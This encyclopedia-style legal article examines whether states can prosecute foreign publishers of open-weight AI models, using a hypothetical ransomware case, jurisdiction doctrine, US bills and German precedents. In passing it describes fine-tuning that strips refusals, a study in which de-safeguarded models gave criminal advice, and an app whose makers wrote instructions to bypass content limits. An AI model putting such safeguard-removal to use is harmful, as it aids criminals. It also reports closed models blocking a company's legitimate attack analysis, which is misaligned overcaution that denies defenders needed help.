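# Extraterritorial Criminal Enforcement Against Publishers of Open-Weight AI Models

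## Open-weight publishing and the parts of a cross-border prosecution

Extraterritorial criminal enforcement against publishers of open-weight AI models is one state's prosecution of a person or company that released a model from another state's territory. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and its publisher is whoever first makes those parameters public. A release in one country makes the model available to users everywhere, so a publisher may live in one state, upload to a server in a second and never visit a third, where somebody uses the model to commit a crime. Searches in December 2026 found no prosecution of this kind, so the relevant law comes mainly from general rules on complicity and jurisdiction and from older cases over encryption software, file-sharing programs, darknet markets and privacy tools.

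### Weights and what happens to them after release

A model's weights are the numbers, more than a trillion of them in the largest open models, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Copying the finished files costs almost nothing. A developer can keep the files private and sell access through servers where staff can log requests, filter them or cut a customer off. A developer who posts the files for download gives up those controls. Many people call downloadable models open source, but "open-weight" is more exact because most developers withhold the training data and code.

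Publishers usually upload their models to Hugging Face, an American company whose site is the main destination for open models according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the number of text-generation models there at more than 200,000. Many of these are altered versions of other models. People train a model further on new data (fine-tuning), or compress it to run on a smaller machine (quantization), and post the result under a new name. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributed 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models that had gone through more of the initial large-scale training, and 4% to quantized ones. A further count found that 7% of downloads were of models two or more rounds of alteration from the original. A criminal therefore often uses a different file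 from the one the publisher posted.

Altering a model can also remove its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights, notes that one person need do this only once, since the altered copy can then pass to any number of users. It adds that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the danger lies mostly with well-resourced actors. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals by accident. Publishers can guard against hostile fine-tuning in advance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety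 Report 2026*, this can be ten times as effective as defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

After release the publisher can do much less. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. The publisher can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A licence that forbids misuse is hard to enforce; Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military users took up Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Even an industry letter defending open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Researchers can plant identifying patterns in a model's weights to help trace it, but nobody has yet made such patterns reliably survive modification.

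A less resigned opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that people who want a banned model must still get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can bind all of these companies. This argument has some force for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. It is weak for models that fit on an office computer, and it does not apply to copies and servers in countries that do not share the ban.

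Open models are now capable enough to make the legal question a practical one. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in hacking ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability, six to seven months behind closed models.

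### The Lin case

A hypothetical case shows how many states a single release can involve. Lin, a national of State A, uploads the weights of a general-purpose model from A to a hosting site in State B. A stranger in State C downloads them, fine-tunes the model until it no longer refuses requests, and uses it in a ransomware attack on a hospital in State D. A patient there, a national of State E, dies as a result. Lin has never been to D and has never dealt with the stranger.

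Lin is the publisher, and the site in B is the host. The stranger is both the modifier and the user, though in practice these are often different people who do not know each other. The victims are the hospital and the patient.

Police in D would look for the stranger first, and states do catch such people across borders. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Finnish authorities detained a 19-year-old dual US-Estonian citizen in April 2026. American prosecutors accuse the suspect of involvement in several break-ins by the hacking group Scattered Spider, and the suspect was in US custody by the end of June. D would turn to Lin if nobody could identify the stranger, if C refused to help, or if D's government wanted to deter future releases as well as punish the attack.

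Lin's blame is harder to judge. The case leaves open whether Lin tested the model for hacking ability before the upload, and what the tests showed. The same weights also have lawful uses, some of them very close to the criminal one. After a break-in to its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it meant submitting real attack commands. According to Uren, the company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware and did in hours what would usually take days. A prosecutor in D would have to explain why a release that helps defenders in this way was nevertheless a crime.

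### What State D may do, and where

International law divides a state's jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to apply its criminal law to given conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of its courts to hear a case and pass judgment. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to arrest, search or seize, which a state may use in another state's territory only with that state's consent.

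A state can have one of these powers without another. Article 38 of Hong Kong's national security law of 2020 extends that law's offences to everyone, anywhere, whatever their nationality, but Hong Kong's police still cannot arrest anyone in Paris. Some states also allow trials in the absence of the accused, so their courts can convict people whom their officers cannot reach. In the Lin case, D's legislature might make it a crime to release a dangerous model anywhere in the world, and a judge in D might issue a warrant for Lin, but neither the law nor the warrant would entitle D's police to act in A.

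Jurisdiction to prescribe requires some connection between the state and the crime. International law recognises several kinds of connection, though states disagree about how far some of them extend.

| Basis | Connection to the state | State that might invoke it against Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Territoriality | The conduct took place there | A, and perhaps B |
| Objective territoriality | An element of a crime begun abroad was completed there | D |
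| Effects principle | Conduct wholly abroad caused harm there | D |
| Active nationality | The accused is its national | A |
| Passive personality | The victim is its national | E |
| Protective principle | The conduct threatened its security or essential functions | D |
| Universal jurisdiction | None, for certain grave crimes | Any state, if the crime is on the list |

A prosecution of Lin in D would have to get through five steps.

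1. D needs an offence that covers what Lin did. Either the release is itself a crime, or it counts as complicity, meaning help or encouragement for the stranger's crime.
2. D needs a basis of jurisdiction from the table above, and D's own legislation must extend the offence to conduct abroad.
3. Prosecutors must prove Lin's mental state, which for most crimes means showing what Lin intended, knew or consciously risked.
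4. D must obtain custody of Lin. Lin may travel to D, or to a third state willing to hand suspects over; otherwise D has to ask A for extradition, which normally requires double criminality, the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both states.
5. A court in D must try the case, on evidence much of which lies elsewhere: Lin's emails and test results in A, the upload records in B, the stranger's computer in C.

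The steps overlap in time. Prosecutors collect evidence of the mental state before they bring a charge, but the court decides only at trial whether that evidence is sufficient. If prosecutors fail to get custody of Lin, the charge can stay open for years, and Lin has to consider it before booking any flight.

Double criminality is an obstacle because national rules on releasing weights differ so much. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that no common standard existed for deciding when a developer may release an advanced model, and that one company could freely publish the kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release. If the release is legal in A, a court there has a simple reason to refuse D's request.

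### Measures that resemble prosecution

Governments and victims can also act against a publisher in ways that news reports often confuse with criminal enforcement. In a criminal case, a state accuses a person of an offence, and a conviction can lead to prison. A regulator can impose an administrative fine, a purely financial penalty that mostly reaches companies doing business in the regulator's market. The European Union's AI Act works largely in this way; BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*, a briefing from February 2026, gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the European Commission's powers to enforce it. In a civil suit, the hospital or the patient's family could claim compensation from Lin. Courts usually require less proof in a civil suit than in a criminal trial, and the losing party does not go to prison.

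Trade restrictions cause the most confusion. The best known is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. A listing cuts a company off from American goods and technology without a charge, trial or finding of guilt. Commerce can also restrict a particular product. On 12 June 2026 it told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

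Trade law and criminal law overlap, since breaking an export rule can be a crime. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, announced an indictment of three people for allegedly conspiring to divert servers containing American AI technology to China. Those charges concern hardware, and none of the three is accused of publishing a model.

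### Where matters stand in late 2026

Two English-language news searches on 6 December 2026 found no prosecution of a foreign publisher solely for releasing general-purpose weights. This is weak evidence that no such case exists anywhere, since a sealed indictment would not appear in the news and a case in a local court might be reported only in the local language. But a public case against a well-known developer would probably have appeared in the searches, because Washington and Beijing were openly disputing open weights that year.

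That dispute has so far been a matter of trade policy. By June 2026 a US interagency panel had approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In July, days before Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model, a White House official accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models, that is, training its own model on their outputs; Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026) in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. Both accusations concern how Moonshot built the model, not its release of the weights.

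After the release, the administration was reportedly considering an Entity List designation for Moonshot and an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Such an order would target the host, which is within American reach, rather than the publisher. Sharma, a law professor, doubts that an outright ban on downloads would be lawful in the United States, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. By September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement one.

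Criminal liability entered the American debate at the end of September, when several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators said they wanted to give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, which is a different problem from a stranger removing the safeguards from a downloaded model. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese developers' most advanced models. If such controls carried criminal penalties, a Chinese publisher in Lin's position could face charges at home, where police can make an arrest without another state's consent.

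## What crime a publisher could be charged with

Prosecutors in State D can charge Lin only with an offence that already existed in D's law when Lin uploaded the weights, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to punish conduct that was not a crime at the time. D may have made releasing a dangerous model a crime in itself. Older laws forbid hacking tools and abuse-image generators, and a court might count the model as one of these. If neither kind of law applies, prosecutors can treat Lin as an accomplice to the stranger's ransomware attack.

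### Making the release itself a crime

The most detailed proposals come from the United States, where Congress was considering several bills on advanced AI in late 2026. These proposals rely mainly on civil penalties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, and a discussion draft followed around the start of December. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promised "civil penalties for violations" and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

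*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill under which government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This requires evaluators to have access to the company's offices, and the sponsors' announcement does not mention foreign developers. The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That rule does not fit the Lin case, because the model did what its user intended.

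Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closer to a release offence, since developers would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain releases, subject to challenge in federal court (Stan 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might also demand proof of reasonable steps. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the penalties were not publicly known. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough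 to qualify, which leaves open whether a foreign publisher could.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create criminal liability for disobeying a federal order to suspend an AI model. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. Breaching its routine duties, such as publishing a transparency report on each new model, would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Under Section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute commentary on the July text. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Disobeying an order would carry a penalty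 of up to $10 million per violation, with each day a new violation, and would be a crime if wilful.

The July text defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such developers must file reports whatever their revenue, and the commentary mentions no nationality test, so Lin could qualify. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce" under federal oversight, but in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not extend a statute to conduct abroad. Prosecutors would want clearer language from Congress before charging someone who uploaded from State A.

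Even with those words, the offence would not cover Lin, because the crime is disobeying an order and nobody had given Lin one. A single death is also far below the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. If Commerce had issued an order before the attack, Lin could have taken down the page but could not have recalled the copies, and a jury would hardly call that failure wilful. A draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October would produce even fewer orders. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to petition a federal court for each order, and that the judge would decide without deferring to the department.

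Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, was aimed at people inside the United States. It would ban the import of AI technology developed in China and punish violations under export-control law, with up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual. An American who downloads Chinese weights arguably imports them, while the publisher in China does not. Congress has not passed the bill. Export-control law can already make it a crime to publish some material, as developers of encryption software had reason to fear in the 1990s.

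D could create an offence that is simple to prove by requiring a licence for every release of an advanced model and punishing unlicensed publishers. Prosecutors would have to show that Lin uploaded a covered model without a licence, but would not have to prove anything about the stranger, the hospital or Lin's intentions. However, an extradition request would fail for lack of double criminality unless A required a licence too.

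### Laws against tools

The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool for generating child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence covers tools made or adapted for that purpose, such as a small add-on trained to produce abuse images, but not a general image model that a determined user can get to produce them. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) notes that such add-ons circulate on the darknet.

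Two treaties apply the same idea to hacking. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires its parties to criminalise the intentional distribution of a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" illegal access, interception, or interference with data or systems. Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, uses nearly the same wording.

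Article 6 of the Budapest Convention covers programs designed or adapted "primarily" to commit certain computer crimes. According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters rejected a rule limited to tools that serve crime exclusively, because prosecutors could almost never prove this, and a rule covering any program a criminal might use. They thought the compromise would usually exclude dual-use tools. Article 6 also expressly exempts the authorised testing or protection of computer systems, and prosecutors must show that the distributor meant the tool to be used for a crime. Parties may opt out of the provision on programs altogether, so even two members of the treaty can differ on whether a tool is illegal.

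Courts have had to decide the purpose of programs that people use in several ways. Security professionals feared that Germany's version of the offence would expose them to prosecution for owning ordinary testing software, and some complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court declined the complaints and read the offence narrowly. Under that reading, a program suitable for crime is covered only if somebody developed or altered it with criminal use in mind and that intention shows outwardly, such as in the program's design or marketing.

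Under this test, the same underlying model can be legal for one person and illegal for another. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on criminal forums in 2023 for writing phishing messages and malware, was reportedly adapted from GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. WormGPT fits the treaty definition, but GPT-J does not. Lin's upload was a general-purpose model, so it would also fall outside the definition unless Lin had advertised it for break-ins or trained it chiefly on attacks. The stranger's altered copy is harder to classify because removing refusals also helps defenders like Hugging Face, whose staff needed a model that would handle real attack commands.

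D could base a broader offence on British law. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply an article, which includes any program or electronic data, while believing that somebody is likely to use it for hacking. The offence depends on the supplier's belief, regardless of what the article was made for. Any one download of a popular open-weight model is very unlikely to lead to an attack, but among a million downloads an attack is close to certain. If a court considered all the downloads together, every publisher of a capable model would be committing an offence. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service would help publishers, since it directs prosecutors to consider whether an article is available through legitimate channels and has many lawful users.

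### Complicity in the attack

Lin's weights helped the stranger, and most legal systems count help even if the criminal could have committed the crime without it. The dispute would be about Lin's state of mind. National rules on this differ enough that the same facts could lead to an acquittal in one country and a conviction in another.

| Standard | What prosecutors must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
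| Purpose | Lin wanted such a crime to succeed | US federal law, as a rule |
| Knowledge | Lin believed that such a crime would happen and that the weights would help | England's Serious Crime Act 2007 |
| Conscious risk | Lin thought such a crime possible and accepted it | Germany and South Korea, within limits |

The leading American authority on technology companies is a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. The companies allegedly knew that the group recruited and raised money on their platforms. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected the claim. Drawing on the criminal law of aiding and abetting, they required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and found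 only the same arm's-length relationship that the companies had with every user. They said a supplier of unusually dangerous goods might be liable for selling them to a terrorist group. A prosecutor could try to fit a model with strong hacking skills into that exception, but the justices had a known buyer in mind, and Lin had never heard of the stranger.

The Court considered the subject again in June 2025 in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, where the harm occurred across a border. Mexico had sued American gun makers, alleging that they supplied dealers they knew were selling to cartel traffickers. The justices held, again unanimously, that a maker does not aid these sales merely by knowing that some of its products will reach criminals and failing to stop it. An American court following these two cases would probably acquit Lin, unless Lin had tried to attract criminals as the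 distributors in the *Grokster* file-sharing case tried to attract copyright infringers.

English prosecutors could use section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, which punishes an act capable of assisting a crime if the person who does it believes that somebody will commit the crime and that the act will help. The crime need not take place. Lin may well have thought that some downloader might attack a hospital, but section 45 requires a belief that someone will. Section 50 also excuses a person who acted reasonably in the circumstances, and Lin could argue that publishing the model was reasonable because it helps defenders.

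Publishers are most exposed to charges that require only conscious risk-taking. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined this standard for image models and child abuse material under German law. Two prosecutors from a Bavarian cybercrime office and two legal scholars separately analysed the same invented scenarios, then settled their differences. In the basic scenario, a user downloads a general-purpose model and makes abuse images at home. The user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be an accessory, but their company may not, because German criminal law does not apply to companies. An accessory must act intentionally, but foreseeing the crime and accepting it is enough. The lawyers thought a charge unlikely if the safeguards were state of the art, because criminal law tolerates the remaining risk. Missing or outdated safeguards could show that the publisher accepted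 the crime.

This is the opinion of four lawyers, who knew of no pending German case against an AI provider. The nearest precedent they cite is discouraging for prosecutors. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because subscribers could reach abuse images through the internet service, but a higher court overturned the verdict in 1999. The Federal Court of Justice has also narrowed accessory liability for everyday professional conduct. A helper who thinks a crime is only possible is normally not an accessory unless the risk was so high that the helper was in effect siding with someone plainly inclined to crime, and Lin dealt with no such person.

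South Korean courts also treat foresight of a possible crime as enough intent for an accessory. *On the Consideration of AI Openness* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes training three open-weight models on questions and answers made from 200 Korean criminal judgments, and later from 600 more on fraud. Models that had refused to answer unethical questions then gave detailed criminal advice. The training took 30 hours of graphics-processor time. This result makes it hard for a publisher to claim that misuse was unforeseeable, though foreseeing misuse in general falls short of accepting a particular crime. The Korean courts also contributed by publishing the judgments, but that would not make them accomplices.

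The experiment also shows how much of the harm can come from the person who modifies a model. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that when a third party alters a model, liability moves mainly to whoever altered it last, because the original developer is further from the user, but that a contributor who enabled the misuse may still be liable. This rule helps Lin less than it seems to because it assumes that the modifier stands between the developer and the criminal. In the Lin case the modifier is the criminal, so Lin would be the only person prosecutors could pursue as an accessory.

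In September 2025, Shanghai's Xuhui District People's Court convicted two makers of Alien Chat, an app for talking with AI companions, of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They had built the app on an existing language model and written instructions to bypass its restrictions on sexual content. The court treated them as producers of the text, even though users had prompted it. Both appealed, and the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the case in January 2026. The two makers ran a paid service and shaped its output themselves, whereas Lin did neither.

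In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which had given its model no such instructions, over ChatGPT's exchanges with the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a felony as a principal, but a chatbot is not a person the state can charge, so prosecutors would have to prove that the company or its staff had the required mental state. OpenAI ran the service, kept records and could have closed the account. A publisher of weights never sees the conversation, so prosecutors lack their best evidence of knowledge and the publisher has no chance to intervene.

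### The patient's death

D could also charge Lin over the death, and might not need to show that Lin accepted the stranger's crime. Many states punish causing death by negligence. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that German law has no accessories to negligence, so it treats everyone responsible as a perpetrator.

Causation then becomes the main obstacle, because the stranger's deliberate attack came between the upload and the death. English courts generally hold that a free and informed act of that kind breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy* (2007) the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a heroin syringe for another man, because the second man had freely injected himself. German courts can be stricter. In January 2018 a Munich court sentenced a man to seven years in prison for offences including negligent homicide, after he had sold a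 pistol over the darknet to the gunman who killed nine people in the city in 2016. The sale itself was illegal, however, and the seller had met the buyer. Prosecutors in D would have to persuade a court that releasing weights breached a duty of care, even though developers disagree about when release is safe.

Prosecutors would also have to prove that the attack caused the patient's death. In September 2020 a woman died after ransomware disabled systems at Düsseldorf's university hospital and her ambulance had to take her to another city. German prosecutors investigated the unknown attackers for negligent homicide, then dropped that part of the case because her condition was so serious that the delay had probably made no difference.

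### Evidence of what a publisher knew

Prosecutors usually have to infer a publisher's state of mind from emails, test results and decisions made before release. The most obvious evidence is a warning. If a researcher told Lin that people were using an earlier version to attack hospitals, and Lin released a stronger version without making changes in response, a court applying the conscious-risk standard could find that Lin accepted the risk. A general warning that open models help hackers proves much less, since every publisher has heard it.

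Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that a licence clause forbidding abuse images gives the provider no protection and may show that the provider foresaw them. They seem right about foresight, but it seems harsh to ignore the clause when deciding whether the publisher accepted that such images would be made, because people often forbid what they do not accept. A court should give the clause more weight against a publisher who did nothing else to prevent the images.

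Safety tests raise a similar problem. If Lin measured the model's hacking ability before the upload, the results prove that Lin knew about it, while a publisher who never tested has less evidence to hand over. American law limits the protection gained by not testing. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court equated wilful blindness with knowledge where a person believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. The German study reaches a similar result on different grounds, suggesting that a technically experienced provider cannot credibly claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse the model. Where regulation requires testing, as the EU's AI Act does for the most capable general-purpose models, a publisher that complies will have incriminating results on file.

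In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot released the weights in November.

A defence lawyer would stress that Moonshot made its product less capable in order to make crime harder, which nobody who wanted attacks to succeed would do. It also chose a measure that holds up better after release than trained refusals do. Under the purpose standard, that should end the case. Under the conscious-risk standard, a prosecutor would begin with the 81%. Moonshot knew that training data affected hacking ability, measured what remained, and published a model that scored well over twice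 as high as the last one. The case would then depend largely on what other models were available that week. If attackers could already download an equally capable one, the release added little danger, and the remaining risk is easier to call tolerable.

The date at which a court assesses the publisher's knowledge also matters. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues hold that a downloadable model's safeguards must be state of the art when the user downloads it. They advise researchers to keep the ability to update what they publish, and caution against permanent archives that prevent updates. Precautions that were adequate at upload may be out of date a year later, and the publisher may have received warnings in between. Prosecutors in the cases over Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, likewise relied on what its developers learned after launch. D's prosecutors would therefore want the download logs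 from B to show whether and when the stranger got the weights there.

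## Jurisdiction based on territory and effects

These charges can succeed only if D's criminal law applies to an upload that Lin made in State A. D's natural argument is that the harm occurred on its territory, because the hospital's computers are in D and the patient died there. The Permanent Court of International Justice accepted a similar argument in 1927 in the Lotus case, which concerned a collision between two ships.

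### The Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with the Turkish coal ship Boz-Kourt, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch, and the Boz-Kourt's captain. A Turkish court convicted both men and sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

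France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule allows it. In its own courts, however, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its law to acts abroad, and limits on that freedom cannot be presumed.

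Many lawyers reject a literal reading of the famous *Lotus* passage, under which D could punish Lin without any connection to the case as long as no rule of international law prohibited it. Judge Loder, dissenting in *Lotus*, argued that a state cannot extend its criminal law to a foreigner's acts on foreign territory without infringing another state's sovereignty. In the *Arrest Warrant* case (2002), three judges of the International Court of Justice wrote that the passage was "the high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations" and that the law had since changed. States that prosecute foreigners for acts abroad now usually name a recognised link, such as the place of the harm or the nationality of the accused. The American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of US foreign relations law requires a "genuine connection". States also reversed the *Lotus* outcome for ship collisions.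 Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may prosecute.

The permissive passage was also unnecessary to the result, because the judges found that the offence had taken effect on the Turkish ship, which they treated as Turkish territory. They observed that courts in many countries regard a crime as committed in their own territory if one of its constituent elements, "and more especially its effects", occurred there. This narrower ground is much less controversial, and D would want to rely on it because the attack on the hospital had its effects in D.

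### Elements of a crime and effects of a crime

The *Lotus* judges mentioned elements and effects together, but lawyers have since distinguished them. Objective territoriality requires that an element of the crime, which the prosecution has to prove, occur in the prosecuting state. If a gunman fires across a border and kills someone, the state where the victim dies can prosecute because the death is an element of murder. The effects principle also covers consequences that are not part of the crime's definition. The standard example is a cartel that raises domestic prices by fixing prices abroad. American courts have applied antitrust law to foreign cartels on this basis since the *Alcoa* case of 1945, and in *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993) the Supreme Court required that the foreign conduct was meant to produce, and did produce, some substantial effect in the United States.

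Few states object to objective territoriality, but the effects principle has been more controversial. In 1980, largely because of American antitrust cases, Britain passed a blocking statute, a law restricting compliance with foreign measures of this kind. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), however, the European Court of Justice accepted a version of the principle for competition law, one that applies if the effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

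Which principle D needs depends on the charge.

| Charge against Lin | Result that D's prosecutors must prove | Basis D needs |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent homicide | The patient's death, in D | Objective territoriality |
| Complicity in the ransomware attack | The stranger's damage to computers in D | Objective territoriality, if complicity follows the main crime |
| Releasing a dangerous model without a licence | None | Effects principle |

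Under section 9(1) of Germany's code, as translated in juris' *Criminal Code* (1998), an offence takes place wherever the offender acted and also wherever the result occurs, "if it is an element of the offence". A crime can therefore have two or more locations. Switzerland and Austria use much the same rule (droit-bilingue.ch, *Swiss Criminal Code*, 1937; JUSLINE, *§ 67 StGB Zeit und Ort der Tat*). The rule is easy to apply to hacking. Schiemann's *Volksverhetzende Inhalte im Internet* (2018) gives the example of a cyberattack launched abroad that damages a computer in Germany. German law applies because the result occurs in Germany.

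Article 22 of the Budapest Convention likewise requires each party to establish jurisdiction over the convention's offences, including aiding and abetting, when they are committed in its territory. According to the explanatory report, this includes attacks from abroad on computers in the territory. D can therefore prosecute the stranger without difficulty. Lin, however, did not attack anything, and what Lin put online was available in D only because it was available everywhere.

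### A file that anyone can open

If making material accessible online were enough to establish jurisdiction, every online publisher would be subject to the criminal law of every state with internet access. German judges came close to accepting this in the case of Fredrick Töben, a German-born Australian citizen who ran the Adelaide Institute, a Holocaust-denial group. Between 1997 and 1999 Töben put English-language articles on an Australian server. The trial court in Mannheim could not establish that anyone in Germany except the investigating police officer had opened them. It held that the offence of incitement to hatred did not apply to the web pages, because Töben had acted only in Australia and the offence required no result.

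Germany's Federal Court of Justice disagreed in *BGH 1 StR 184/00* (2000). Incitement requires a statement suited to disturbing the public peace. The court treated that suitability as a result of the offence, one that occurs wherever the statement could disturb the peace, so German law applied even though no disturbance had occurred. Töben still won a retrial on a separate ground. His court-appointed lawyer had been convicted over statements made in another Holocaust-denial trial and was too afraid of further prosecution to defend him.

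The ruling does not make availability sufficient in every case, because the judges also looked for a link that international law would recognise. They found a strong one, since the articles were almost entirely about Germany, Töben wanted Germans to read them, and Germany's history gave it a particular reason to suppress them. Lin's model has no such tie to D. If a prosecutor argued that a model able to attack any hospital is dangerous in D, the same argument would apply in every country with hospitals.

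Another panel of the Bundesgerichtshof took a narrower view in *BGH 3 StR 88/14* (2014). The defendant had set up a YouTube channel from a computer in the Czech Republic and posted swastikas on it, which at least two people in Germany had viewed. The judges acquitted him on this count. They said a result must be a change in the outside world that is separable from the act. The offence of displaying banned symbols is complete as soon as someone displays them, so it has no such result that could occur in Germany. They also held that a person acts where the person is, regardless of how far away people can see the symbols or where the server is.

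The judges acknowledged that people might now cross the border to post such material, and left it to the legislature to close the gap. The government responded with the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines … Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2020), which extended German law to the foreign posting of propaganda, banned symbols, incitement to hatred and incitement to crime, but only if the material reaches people in Germany and the offender is German or has their livelihood there. Töben, an Australian living in Australia, would therefore fall outside the new rule. Parliament applied the same conditions to operators of criminal trading platforms, who must also aim to facilitate crimes in Germany. KriPoZ's *Synopse Menschenhandel RefE* (2025), which compares the code with a draft reform, shows no change to that group of provisions.

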